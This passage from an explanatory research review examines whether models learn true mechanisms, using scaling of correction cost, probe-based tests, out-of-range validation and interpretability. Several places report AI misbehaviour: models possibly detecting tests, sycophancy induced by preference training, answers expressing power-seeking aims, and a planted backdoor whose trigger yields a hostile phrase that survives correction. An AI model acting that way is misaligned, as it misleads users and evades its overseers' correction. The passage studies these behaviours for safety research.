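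The last two columns also conflict for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which had the clearest internal signal of the four Qwen models in the table but did slightly worse than chance when asked. A forecast based on internal signals therefore cannot establish how a model will act. Neither study shows that its models behaved differently because they detected a test.

### Why later training can break the trend

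A scaling law for loss usually describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then train the model further on different data to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Two models with the same size and pretraining loss can therefore behave quite differently after this later training.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that training after pretraining can produce sycophancy. The method trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Sycophancy rose with the number of pairs, roughly along a power law, and its curve resembled the one for how well the model learned the preferences. Matching the fully trained model's sycophancy took at least 75,000 pairs. The researchers could remove more than 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy, so its cause was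 spread thinly across the data. A curve based only on the pretrained model's size would leave out this influence.

Later training can also change how a behaviour depends on size. Canale cites an experiment on models with 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers. Larger models were harder to provoke if they had been trained further on human feedback, but size made no clear difference among models without that training. A researcher who extended this flat trend to the models trained on feedback would have missed their improvement with size.

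Developers change their training methods between generations, so trends across released models reflect those changes as well as size. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them tended to agree with users. Average sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could have been due to chance. This is consistent with a link between size and sycophancy in pretrained models, because developers may have offset it in later training.

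Canale therefore proposes measuring how much further training it takes to correct a behaviour at each model size. In a pilot study, Canale applied the same correction method to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, the models learned to give the same answer whether or not the prompt described a person with a stated opinion, and the computation needed to reach a fixed target was proportional to N^0.89, where N is the number of parameters. The computation was proportional to N^0.48 for answers that expressed undesirable aims, such as seeking power, and to N^−0.05 for false answers.

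The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. These exponents imply that correcting it takes about 83 times as much computation for sycophancy, 11 times as much for undesirable aims and slightly less for false answers. Each training example takes more computation in a larger model, so even the sycophancy figure implies that the largest model needs somewhat fewer examples. Canale classed the sycophancy result as undetermined because the uncertainty was too large to say whether the computation needed grows more slowly than model size.

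Extending such curves to larger models is also risky because a curve may track the sum of several problems that grow at different rates, and the fastest-growing one may be too small to notice in small models. For example, if the sum is N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5, where N is model size in multiples of the smallest model, the second term is 1% of the first at N = 1 but equals it at N = 100.

| Size, N | True cost | Cost predicted from the first two sizes |
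|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 348 | 41 |

A power law fitted to the two smallest sizes underestimates the cost at the largest by a factor of more than eight. Canale proves that extrapolating this way always underestimates a cost that is a sum of power laws with different exponents. In the pilot study, the costs for undesirable aims and false answers did rise faster among the larger models than among the smaller ones.

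The measured effort of correcting a model does not include behaviours that researchers have not detected. Canale also trained models to respond to a secret trigger with a hostile phrase, then tried to remove the behaviour. Between 128 and 256 corrective examples were enough when they included the trigger, but without it the behaviour persisted at four of the five model sizes tested.

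## Behavioural tests for a missing mechanism

A model can predict ordinary cases well without having learned the right mechanism, so researchers need other evidence that it has. They can look for the mechanism inside the model, but large networks are hard to interpret, and companies often keep theirs private. Researchers can instead give the model tasks on which the right mechanism and an imitation of it lead to different answers.

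### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests how a trained model learns something new. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can work out a great deal from a few measurements, because the laws limit what the other measurements could be. If a model has learned the same laws, its predictions after a little further training should obey them.

The tester first proposes a world model, which here means a list of the states a system can be in and a rule for finding the state that each input leads to. In a board game, the input might be a list of moves and the state the resulting arrangement of pieces. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The probe then works as follows:

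1. Flip a coin for each state to give it an output of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of inputs, each labelled with its state's output.
3. Record the copy's guesses for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new coin flips and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.

Two inputs that lead to the same state should always get the same guess, and two that lead to different states should often get different ones. The probe has a score for each:

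R = share of same-state pairs that get the same guess

D = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same guess

Both are averages over all the fine-tuned copies. For example, suppose inputs w and x lead to state 1 and inputs y and z lead to state 2, but the model has wrongly learned to treat x as if it led to state 2. Four datasets cover every result of the two coin flips.

| Output of state 1 | Output of state 2 | Guess for w | Guess for x | Guess for y | Guess for z |
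|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The guesses for w and x match in two datasets, and those for y and z match in all four, so R = 6/8 = 0.75. The four different-state pairs give 16 comparisons. The guess for w matches those for y and z in two datasets each, and the guess for x matches them in all four, so D = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25.

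A perfect model has a D of only 0.5, because two coins agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, 2R − 1 and 2D do this.

| Model | R | D | Rescaled R | Rescaled D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Treats x as state 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always guesses 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

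The last two rows show why the probe needs both scores, since a useless model can get full marks on either one.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The input listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next position. Its forecasts were very accurate. At 100 steps ahead, their mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

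The state of a solar system varies continuously, so the researchers adapted the probe. They fine-tuned copies of the network to predict simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, then compared their predictions with those of a simple model given these quantities directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

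They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have inferred that mass from positions alone. The fine-tuning data made up for this by including the true force at two moments in every test system.

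The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's force predictions. It produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples of predictions from a simple model that was given the true masses and distances.

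Although the network's position predictions were nearly perfect, it is safer to conclude that its force predictions follow no simple law than that it calculates with five laws of gravity. All the samples came from this one network's predictions for one set of test systems, and a search for a formula can give unstable results when no simple formula fits.

### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested several types of network on two simpler worlds. One was a lattice, a row of two to five positions along which something moves left or right or stays still. The other was the board game Othello. The networks trained on lists of moves, and their top prediction for the next move was legal every time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

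The probe's scores on the lattice were high with two or three positions and fell as the number of positions grew. The table gives rescaled scores for two of the designs. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time.

| Network | R, five-position lattice | D, five-position lattice | R, Othello | D, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
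| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The networks seemed to group boards by the moves they allow. For pairs of different boards, the trained transformer's D was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right, which is understandable because it was originally trained only to predict moves.

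### Tests on general language models

Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune the leading language models of 2025, so they put the data in a prompt. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments in each of five solar systems, along with the true size of the force at ten of those moments, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to predict the remaining values, and most of their predictions were poor.

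With Newton's law, one known force would have been enough, because only the distance changes along an orbit. The models must have trained on many descriptions of that law, so the difficulty was probably in recognising that it applied. But the test was small, and all three models are now out of date.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) changes the laws of physics. In one imaginary world, force equals mass times velocity, and in another, Aristotle's physics is true. Models from three developers passed 6 of 15 trials in each world. In Aristotle's world, GPT passed four of its five trials, Claude two and Gemini none. The models failed because they reintroduced Newtonian ideas. Aristotle's world was a demanding test because most of what the models had learned about his physics came from texts that refute it.

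*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models that accept both images and text. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions about physical scenes but struggled with Newtonian physics.

### What fine-tuning can miss

One objection to the probe is that a model may have learned a mechanism but fail to use it when fine-tuned. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work on a transformer trained on Othello moves, in which researchers could read the board from the network's internal values and change its predicted moves by changing those values. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple readout of this network identified the contents of squares with 99% accuracy. So a network much like the ones that did badly on the probe did represent the board.

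*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from transformers that had learned to combine two facts, such as who someone's mother is and who employs her. After fine-tuning on new facts, the models could use a new fact in the first step but not in the second. A test using only new facts could therefore have suggested that they had no procedure for combining facts, when they had one that worked for old facts.

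Vafa and colleagues' own results are also a reason for caution. Training on Othello moves left the transformer's R almost unchanged and lowered its D. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more pieces, the same training raised its accuracy from 75% to 96%. Across several network designs and three tasks of this kind, the correlation between probe scores and performance ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

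The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. When it rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The probe is therefore more useful for comparing models under identical conditions than for assessing a single model.

Vafa and colleagues reply that reading a state from a network does not show that the network uses it. People adapt foundation models to new tasks, so a model's behaviour after adaptation matters. Both sides can be right about Othello, because a network can represent the board accurately and still make little use of that representation when learning a new task.

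Another objection is that the tester chooses the world model. A low score shows only that the network does not generalise according to that world model, and the network may be following another sensible description of the same data. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They were able to test whether networks group boards by legal moves only because they had thought of that possibility. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* also objects to calling these networks foundation models, and results from a network trained only on orbits may not apply to models with much broader training.

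### Obtaining Newtonian behaviour

Later work suggests that the training setup caused much of the failure on orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released network and found that it had learned the order of the bins only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate distances or forces reliably.

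In small experiments on waves, using ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data to produce an equally good map of positions. Widening the network's internal representation beyond a modest size hardly helped. Greater scale was therefore an inefficient way to fix a problem that using fewer bins, or none, could avoid.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the networks could use. They measured how well a linear readout could recover various quantities from the networks' internal values, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

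| Past positions available | Readout of force | Readout of the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given only two positions has to compute how gravity bends the path at each step, as Newton did. A network given 100 can fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as Kepler did. The Keplerian network made more accurate forecasts, so a researcher choosing by accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian one.

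An ellipse correctly describes an undisturbed orbit, but the network's method would matter if a passing object knocked the planet onto a new path. A network that used only the last two positions could predict the new path from two positions on it, while one that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 would mix positions from the old and new orbits.

Liu and colleagues' result is good evidence that transformers can learn to represent Newtonian forces, but their task was easier than the original. Every orbit had the same central mass, so the network did not have to learn how force depends on mass. They also looked for forces inside the network rather than repeating the fine-tuning probe, so it is unclear whether their network would adapt better to new tasks.

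Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, fine-tuned networks to predict forces. They still used binned positions, but measured them relative to the star and added a training objective about how a planet's representation changes over time. They scored the predicted direction of the force from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. With these changes, the average score over 16 cases rose from 0.337 to 0.544. A score of 0.544 is equivalent to being off by about 57 degrees every time, which is still far from Newton's law, where gravity always points towards the star. The result also comes from a single pretraining run of each network.

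### Withholding what a rule implies

Another kind of test avoids fine-tuning. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that lead from one to another. In one world, left and right always undo each other, so if left leads from state 2 to state 1, right leads from state 1 to state 2. The researchers withheld 5% of the moves from training, all of which followed from the rule and the remaining 95%.

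Networks trained in the usual way to predict the next state fitted the training moves but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Larger networks and more computation did not help. About 64% of the wrong answers matched what a network would give if two different actions had the same effect, although the training data contradicted this in almost every state.

Detkov and Thomson then hid the intermediate states during training, so that a network had to work out the combined effect of two actions. Average accuracy on the withheld moves rose to 96% for three kinds of rule. The training paths were the same, so the usual method had failed even though the paths contained enough evidence. The new method still did not work for rules under which repeating an action several times leads back to the start. It also reached only 49% on moves that required two rounds of inference, unless the training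 paths were longer.

### Validation on a strip beyond the training range

Aguilar and colleagues propose choosing between models that fit the training data equally well by testing them on a thin strip of data just beyond the training range. A researcher with no such data can create a strip by training on a narrower range. For example, someone with clips of balls at speeds of 1 to 4 could train on speeds up to 3.5 and use the rest for validation.

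Suppose two processes differ by at most e within the training window, in the root-mean-square sense, and that the gap between them grows by at least r for each unit of distance beyond the boundary. At a distance u the gap is at least ru. The average of (ru)² over a strip of width w is r²w²/3, so the typical gap on the strip is at least rw/√3. This is at least as large as e if

w ≥ √3 e/r

The condition makes the strip at least as informative per measurement as the window, but whether a test succeeds also depends on noise. With m measurements on the strip, noise of standard deviation s and a typical gap d, the best test picks the right process with probability Φ(d√m/2s). The table uses e = 0.001, r = 0.1, s = 0.1 and 100 measurements, and assumes the gap grows at exactly rate r.

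| Where the measurements come from | Typical gap | Chance of picking the right process |
|---|---|---|
| Training window | 0.001 | 52% |
| Strip of width 0.017 (the minimum) | 0.001 | 52% |
| Strip of width 0.17 | 0.01 | 69% |
| Strip of width 0.5 | 0.029 | 93% |
| Strip of width 1 | 0.058 | 99.8% |

Validation on a strip chose the sine-and-cosine inputs in all 300 trials of the test where cross-validation chose them in 244. It was equally reliable across a wide range of noise levels.

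The method can only select among the listed candidates, and in practice nobody knows e or r in advance. It also misses differences that begin beyond the strip, so a strip that ends at speed 4 will not reveal a new mechanism that takes effect at speed 6.

### A check based on sparse equations

Training a full model on each candidate description of the inputs, such as raw values, logarithms or sines, may take too long when there are many. Aguilar and colleagues suggest a quicker check based on SINDy, a method for finding an equation with only a few terms. The researcher fits such an equation to the training data for each description, then measures its error outside the training range. A very small error suggests that the description suits the process.

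The researchers tried this on 2,362 real planets outside the solar system. Kepler's third law relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from its star and the star's mass, and the relationship is a straight line when plotted in logarithms. The researchers fitted equations to planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested them on those farther out. An error of 1 is about as large as the values themselves.

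| Description of the inputs | Error within the range | Error beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of distance and star mass | 0.0007 | 0.012 |
| Logarithms of distance and star temperature | 0.0011 | 0.037 |
| Distance and star mass, unchanged | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| Distance unchanged, logarithm of star mass | 0.006 | 670,000 |

In 35 artificial cases, the error was at most 0.00004 for descriptions the researchers had marked as right and at least 0.096 for those they had marked as wrong. The separation was less clear for the planets, where star temperature did nearly as well as star mass, presumably because heavier stars tend to be hotter.

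Like a validation strip, this check requires data from beyond the training range. It also does not help when none of the available terms can express the process. For one function that the terms could not express, every description left a large error, and the check could not rank the descriptions.

### A procedure for practitioners

People who rely on a model can begin by training it without cases in which the mechanism matters, then testing it on those cases, as in the experiment that removed strong cyclones from the training data. If the model predicts them correctly, it did not need examples of them, but it may still fail on cases less like its training data. If it fails, people should not rely on it for such cases, though a different input format or training method might work with the same data. The training data must exclude similar cases everywhere, because a model that has seen such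 storms in another ocean could apply what it learned there, which would test translocation rather than extrapolation. Users of a commercial model cannot retrain it, but they can invent cases that are unlikely to be in its training data.

The next step is to vary one factor at a time. Chu and colleagues found that different designs of physics model have different weaknesses, which a single average would hide. DPOT was the most sensitive to new conditions, while MORPH was prone to errors that build up over long predictions. Where theory predicts the size of an effect, the tester can check for that size, as testers did in the earthquake experiment with the lengthening of wide swings. Varying one factor can locate a failure, but it will miss any failure that occurs only when two factors change together.

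The tester should also intervene on a cause and compare the predicted effect with the real one. Christou and colleagues doubled the mass of the star without retraining their network. Doubling the mass doesn't change the direction of the force, so a network with the right mechanism would have scored just as well on direction, but their network's score fell from 0.544 to 0.413. An intervention can expose a correlation that holds only in passive data, but it doesn't test causes that nobody changed.

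A simple baseline shows how much of a score is easy to achieve. In one of Detkov and Thomson's experiments, a model picked the correct next view from a virtual camera about half the time, out of many candidates. Shifting the pixels of the current view was right more than 40% of the time. As with the linear baselines for gene perturbations, a model that cannot beat this baseline has not shown that it learned the mechanism, and even a model that beats it may only have found a better shortcut.

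Finally, the tester should check that the score does not create the failure, by scoring a perfect answer and a deliberately uninformative one in the same way. If the score does not clearly separate them, a poor result is weak evidence about the model. A second measure is also useful, because a change can improve a model on one measure and worsen it on another. When Christou and colleagues added information about the geometry of each pair of bodies to a network, its position error fell by about two thirds, but angular momentum, which is constant in true orbits, varied more in its predicted orbits.

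## What looking inside a model can show

Two models can get the same score on familiar cases by different methods, and only one of those methods may work on unfamiliar cases. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal calculations, might reveal the difference before either model fails. Behavioural tests can reveal it only if the tester has suitable unfamiliar cases.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted every training string. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also requires every bracket to open before it closes.

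| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Valid | Valid | Training |
|))) | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| ))(( | Valid | Invalid | Test only |

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kinds they were trained on. On the third kind, 66 networks followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 used a cruder rule, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. That rule gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid training strings, so these networks must have suppressed it on familiar strings.

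### Probes, edits and circuit tracing

A linear probe is a simple formula for reading a quantity from a network's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. To look for speed in a video model, a researcher would run the model on many clips of balls with known speeds and record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on at one layer. The researcher would then choose weights that bring

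estimated speed = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

as close as possible to the true speeds, and test the formula on new clips. The model itself does not change.

An accurate probe is evidence that the model represents the quantity, especially if the same kind of probe does much worse on the raw input or on an untrained network. But as Vafa and colleagues point out, several descriptions of a system may be readable from the same activations, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. Results also depend on which description the researcher chooses. In Othello networks, probes that labelled pieces as black or white gave different results from probes that labelled them as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

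A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the method finds only quantities that a network stores in this simple form. The assumption that networks store quantities this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and the Alignment Forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes it as one of two theories behind much current interpretability work.

Editing a model's activations tests whether the model uses what it represents. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on questions such as whether an item's price lies between two limits. Suppose the model checks the lower and upper limits separately. A researcher could run the model on one question, copy the activations thought to hold the result of the lower-limit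 check, and insert them while the model answers another question.

| Run | Limits | Price | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | $5 to $9 | $4 | No | Yes | No |
| Source of the copied activations | $2 to $6 | $8 | Yes | No | No |
| Original question after the edit | $5 to $9 | $4 | Yes (copied) | Yes | Yes |

The model answers "no" to both questions, so an edit that changes the answer to "yes" is good evidence that the model combines the two checks in this way. Researchers repeat the edit with many pairs of questions and count how often the answer changes as predicted.

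Ablation, a cruder kind of edit, removes or flattens part of the network's activity. It can miss a mechanism if other parts of the network compensate. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues flattened their networks' attention, the set of weights that determines how much each position in a string influences another. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on unfamiliar strings was substantial. The correlation between the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings was only 0.24. A part of the network may therefore matter a great deal on other data even if ablating it has little effect on ordinary data.

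Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, follows a calculation from the input to the answer:

1. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the model. Its units, called features, are easier to interpret than the original neurons because only a few are active at a time.
2. They run one prompt and record the active features.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
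4. They remove the weakest links, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
5. They suppress or strengthen some of these features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The first four steps produce a hypothesis about what the model represents and how it uses that information. The last step, an activation edit, tests the hypothesis. Each diagram describes one prompt, and the substitute only approximates the original calculation, so the diagram may omit some of the mechanism.

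### A decoded mechanism: modular addition

The best-known success came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues decoded a small transformer that performed modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after nine o'clock, for example, is two o'clock. Adding angles gives the same answer. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees, which makes 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

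The network used a similar method on a clock with 113 positions. It placed each number on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of an angle, then combined the two numbers with identities such as

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

The network in effect chose an answer by comparing the combined angle with the angle of every candidate. The cosine of the difference is 1 for the correct candidate and less for the others. On a circle with 113 positions, the next number still scores 0.998, so a single circle barely separates them. The network therefore used several circles, with numbers going round each one at a different frequency. The table illustrates this with frequencies of 1, 40 and 50 turns per 113 steps.

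| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 40 | Frequency 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Wrong by 1 | 1.00 | −0.61 | −0.94 | −0.5 |
| Wrong by 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | −0.47 | 1.4 |

The method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that never appeared in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ablation experiments supported this account, so the evidence covers what the network uses as well as what it represents.

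The decoding also explained grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, becomes accurate on new ones. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the general method forms gradually while the memorised answers still interfere with it. Test accuracy jumps when training removes those answers. Someone who knew what to look for could have seen the general method forming while test accuracy was still poor.

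A more recent paper, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), gives strong evidence for the same point in networks of a simpler design. Some of these networks had so many wrong answers in their training data that they could not generalise, yet their internal wave patterns had nearly the right alignment. When the researchers extracted these alignments and built idealised networks from them, accuracy rose from 0.40% to 95.8%. The researchers supplied the idealised design, so the original networks did not contain a complete working method, but they had learned much more of it than their scores suggested.

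Other work has found similar wave patterns in different kinds of network, including the recurrent networks studied in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025). But *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network's random starting values determine which frequencies it uses, and some training settings produce a different method altogether. Researchers who have decoded one network therefore still have to check others.

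### Partial rules in arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues found that language models often did ordinary arithmetic with a collection of rules that each applied only in certain cases, such as when a number fell within a particular range. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reviews this study among several in which models appeared to combine many partial rules.

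Anthropic used circuit tracing to study how a Claude model added 36 and 59, and found a related pattern. One path through the model estimated the size of the answer, roughly as "about 40 plus about 50 is about 92". Another computed the last digit, 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

This method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from it. If the estimate were 89 instead, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the model would be wrong by exactly 10. The trace therefore suggests that the model may make errors of exactly 10 on sums where its estimate is likely to be rough. Researchers would still need to test this, because another path might correct the error.

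The modular addition network also combines several imprecise parts, since no single frequency clearly identifies the answer, but each frequency applies to every pair of numbers. A rule that applies only between 30 and 60 doesn't help with a sum involving 700, so a collection of such rules can be accurate throughout the training range but have gaps beyond it.

Larger models may fill these gaps without replacing the partial rules. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 every time as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single procedure for adding objects of any kind, or just more special cases. Correct answers alone don't show which, and these models are now several generations old.

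### Physical quantities inside models

Probes can also find physical quantities, as they did with the force of gravity in Liu and colleagues' orbit networks. Receptive fields in weather models give less specific information because they do not show what a network calculates.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that when a video model shows an apple falling, it may have calculated the motion or simply followed a text prompt that said the apple falls. Most video models also refer back to earlier frames instead of keeping a compact record of the scene's current state, so a researcher looking for mass or speed has no obvious place to start. If a probe did find the apple's speed, changing that value inside the model while keeping the prompt the same should make the apple fall faster or slower.

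### Correct outputs from disordered representations

Many researchers expect a model's internal representations to become better organised as its performance improves with scale. Kumar and colleagues call this expectation representational optimism and argue that it may be wrong. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. "Entangled" means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

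Kumar and colleagues' main experiment compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as input, then outputs the pixel's colour. Because there are so few inputs, the researchers could draw every neuron's activity as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and software produced variations on them. The researchers trained the other, which has the same architecture, from random starting values to reproduce the Picbreeder skull.

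The finished images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. The trained network's activity is an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final output. When the researchers changed individual weights, some changes to the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas changes to the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

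This is strong evidence that a network can produce a correct output without orderly internals, but weak evidence about large models. The network was trained to reproduce one image, and its training data included every pixel, so learning that skulls are symmetrical did not help it. Training on many different skulls would reward a network for learning the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues did not run that experiment. They acknowledge that it might produce a unified representation, but they also think it might produce more disorder with a lower loss. Their evidence from language and image models is mostly inconsistent answers to similar requests, which could have other causes.

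The trained network still looked disordered when Kumar and colleagues used a standard method to look for combinations of neurons instead of examining single ones, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They argue that internal order matters even when every output is correct, because it affects what a network can learn next and how it handles cases with little training data.

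Later experiments support part of that reply. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors, compared networks that represent the function |x|, which gives the size of a number without its sign. They built some networks by hand to use a single rule for positive and negative numbers, and trained others in the usual way. They then repeatedly retrained the networks on positive numbers only, changing the slope and then restoring it. The hand-built networks stayed much more accurate on negative numbers, but this advantage disappeared if the change in slope was too large.

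A network with an orderly internal representation can still extrapolate incorrectly. Lehman and Stanley point out that |x| matches a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1. At x = 2, however, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0, so a network trained only on the range where they match could neatly represent the wrong function.

Ordinary training can also produce more orderly networks than the skull experiment suggests. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what was left. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could alter slightly without making its picture unrecognisable. Networks produced by their method scored above zero on all three test images,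 while those produced by three standard shrinking methods scored zero. A weight that hardly affects the picture also passes this test, so the score partly measures robustness. For each image, the score peaked at an intermediate number of layers.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, directly encouraged order in a network's activations. They trained a second network to compress those activations and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. On a modular division task, the median network with this penalty generalised in about one-twelfth as many training steps as the median network without it, not counting the training of the second network.

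These experiments all used small networks, so they do not show whether disorder fades with scale. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that it does. It tested transformers with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on tasks that were harder or easier to represent internally. The harder tasks delayed generalisation, and this delay grew with model size.

### Predicting a failure from internal activity

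Li, Kaufmann and colleagues come close to predicting an out-of-distribution failure from a network's internals alone. They used only familiar strings to look for attention heads (parts of the network) that distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. A network with such a head seemed likely to follow the nesting rule.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head, so its absence was a much less reliable sign that a network did not follow the rule. The other 32% may have applied the rule in a way this method could not detect.

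The researchers also tested whether internal activity helped predict a network's behaviour once its training settings were known. They scored each predictor by its chance of ranking a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the test networks shared their training settings with networks whose behaviour was already known, the settings alone scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. With a new combination of settings, the settings scored 0.54 and the heads 0.73, so looking inside was most useful when there was no record of similar networks.

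Some of the heads that predicted a network would follow the nesting rule made it less likely to do so. When the researchers flattened the attention of networks with these heads, the networks followed the rule more often. In a separate experiment, 79 transformers turned English statements into questions. One kind of head again predicted which grammatical rule a network would apply to unfamiliar sentences, but removing these heads made almost no difference. An internal pattern can be a useful warning sign even if it does not cause the behaviour.

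Huang, Tao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which signs are reliable, but they compared questions put to one model rather than different models. They wanted to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly after a change in wording or format. Their most successful method runs the model on the new question, copies the activations that hold a key intermediate result, and inserts them while the model processes familiar questions that it answers correctly. If the answers then change as that result implies, the model is probably solving the new question in its usual way.

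The next table gives the results for the price questions, using the same kind of score, here for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Linear probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Copying the key result into familiar questions | 0.907 | 0.856 |

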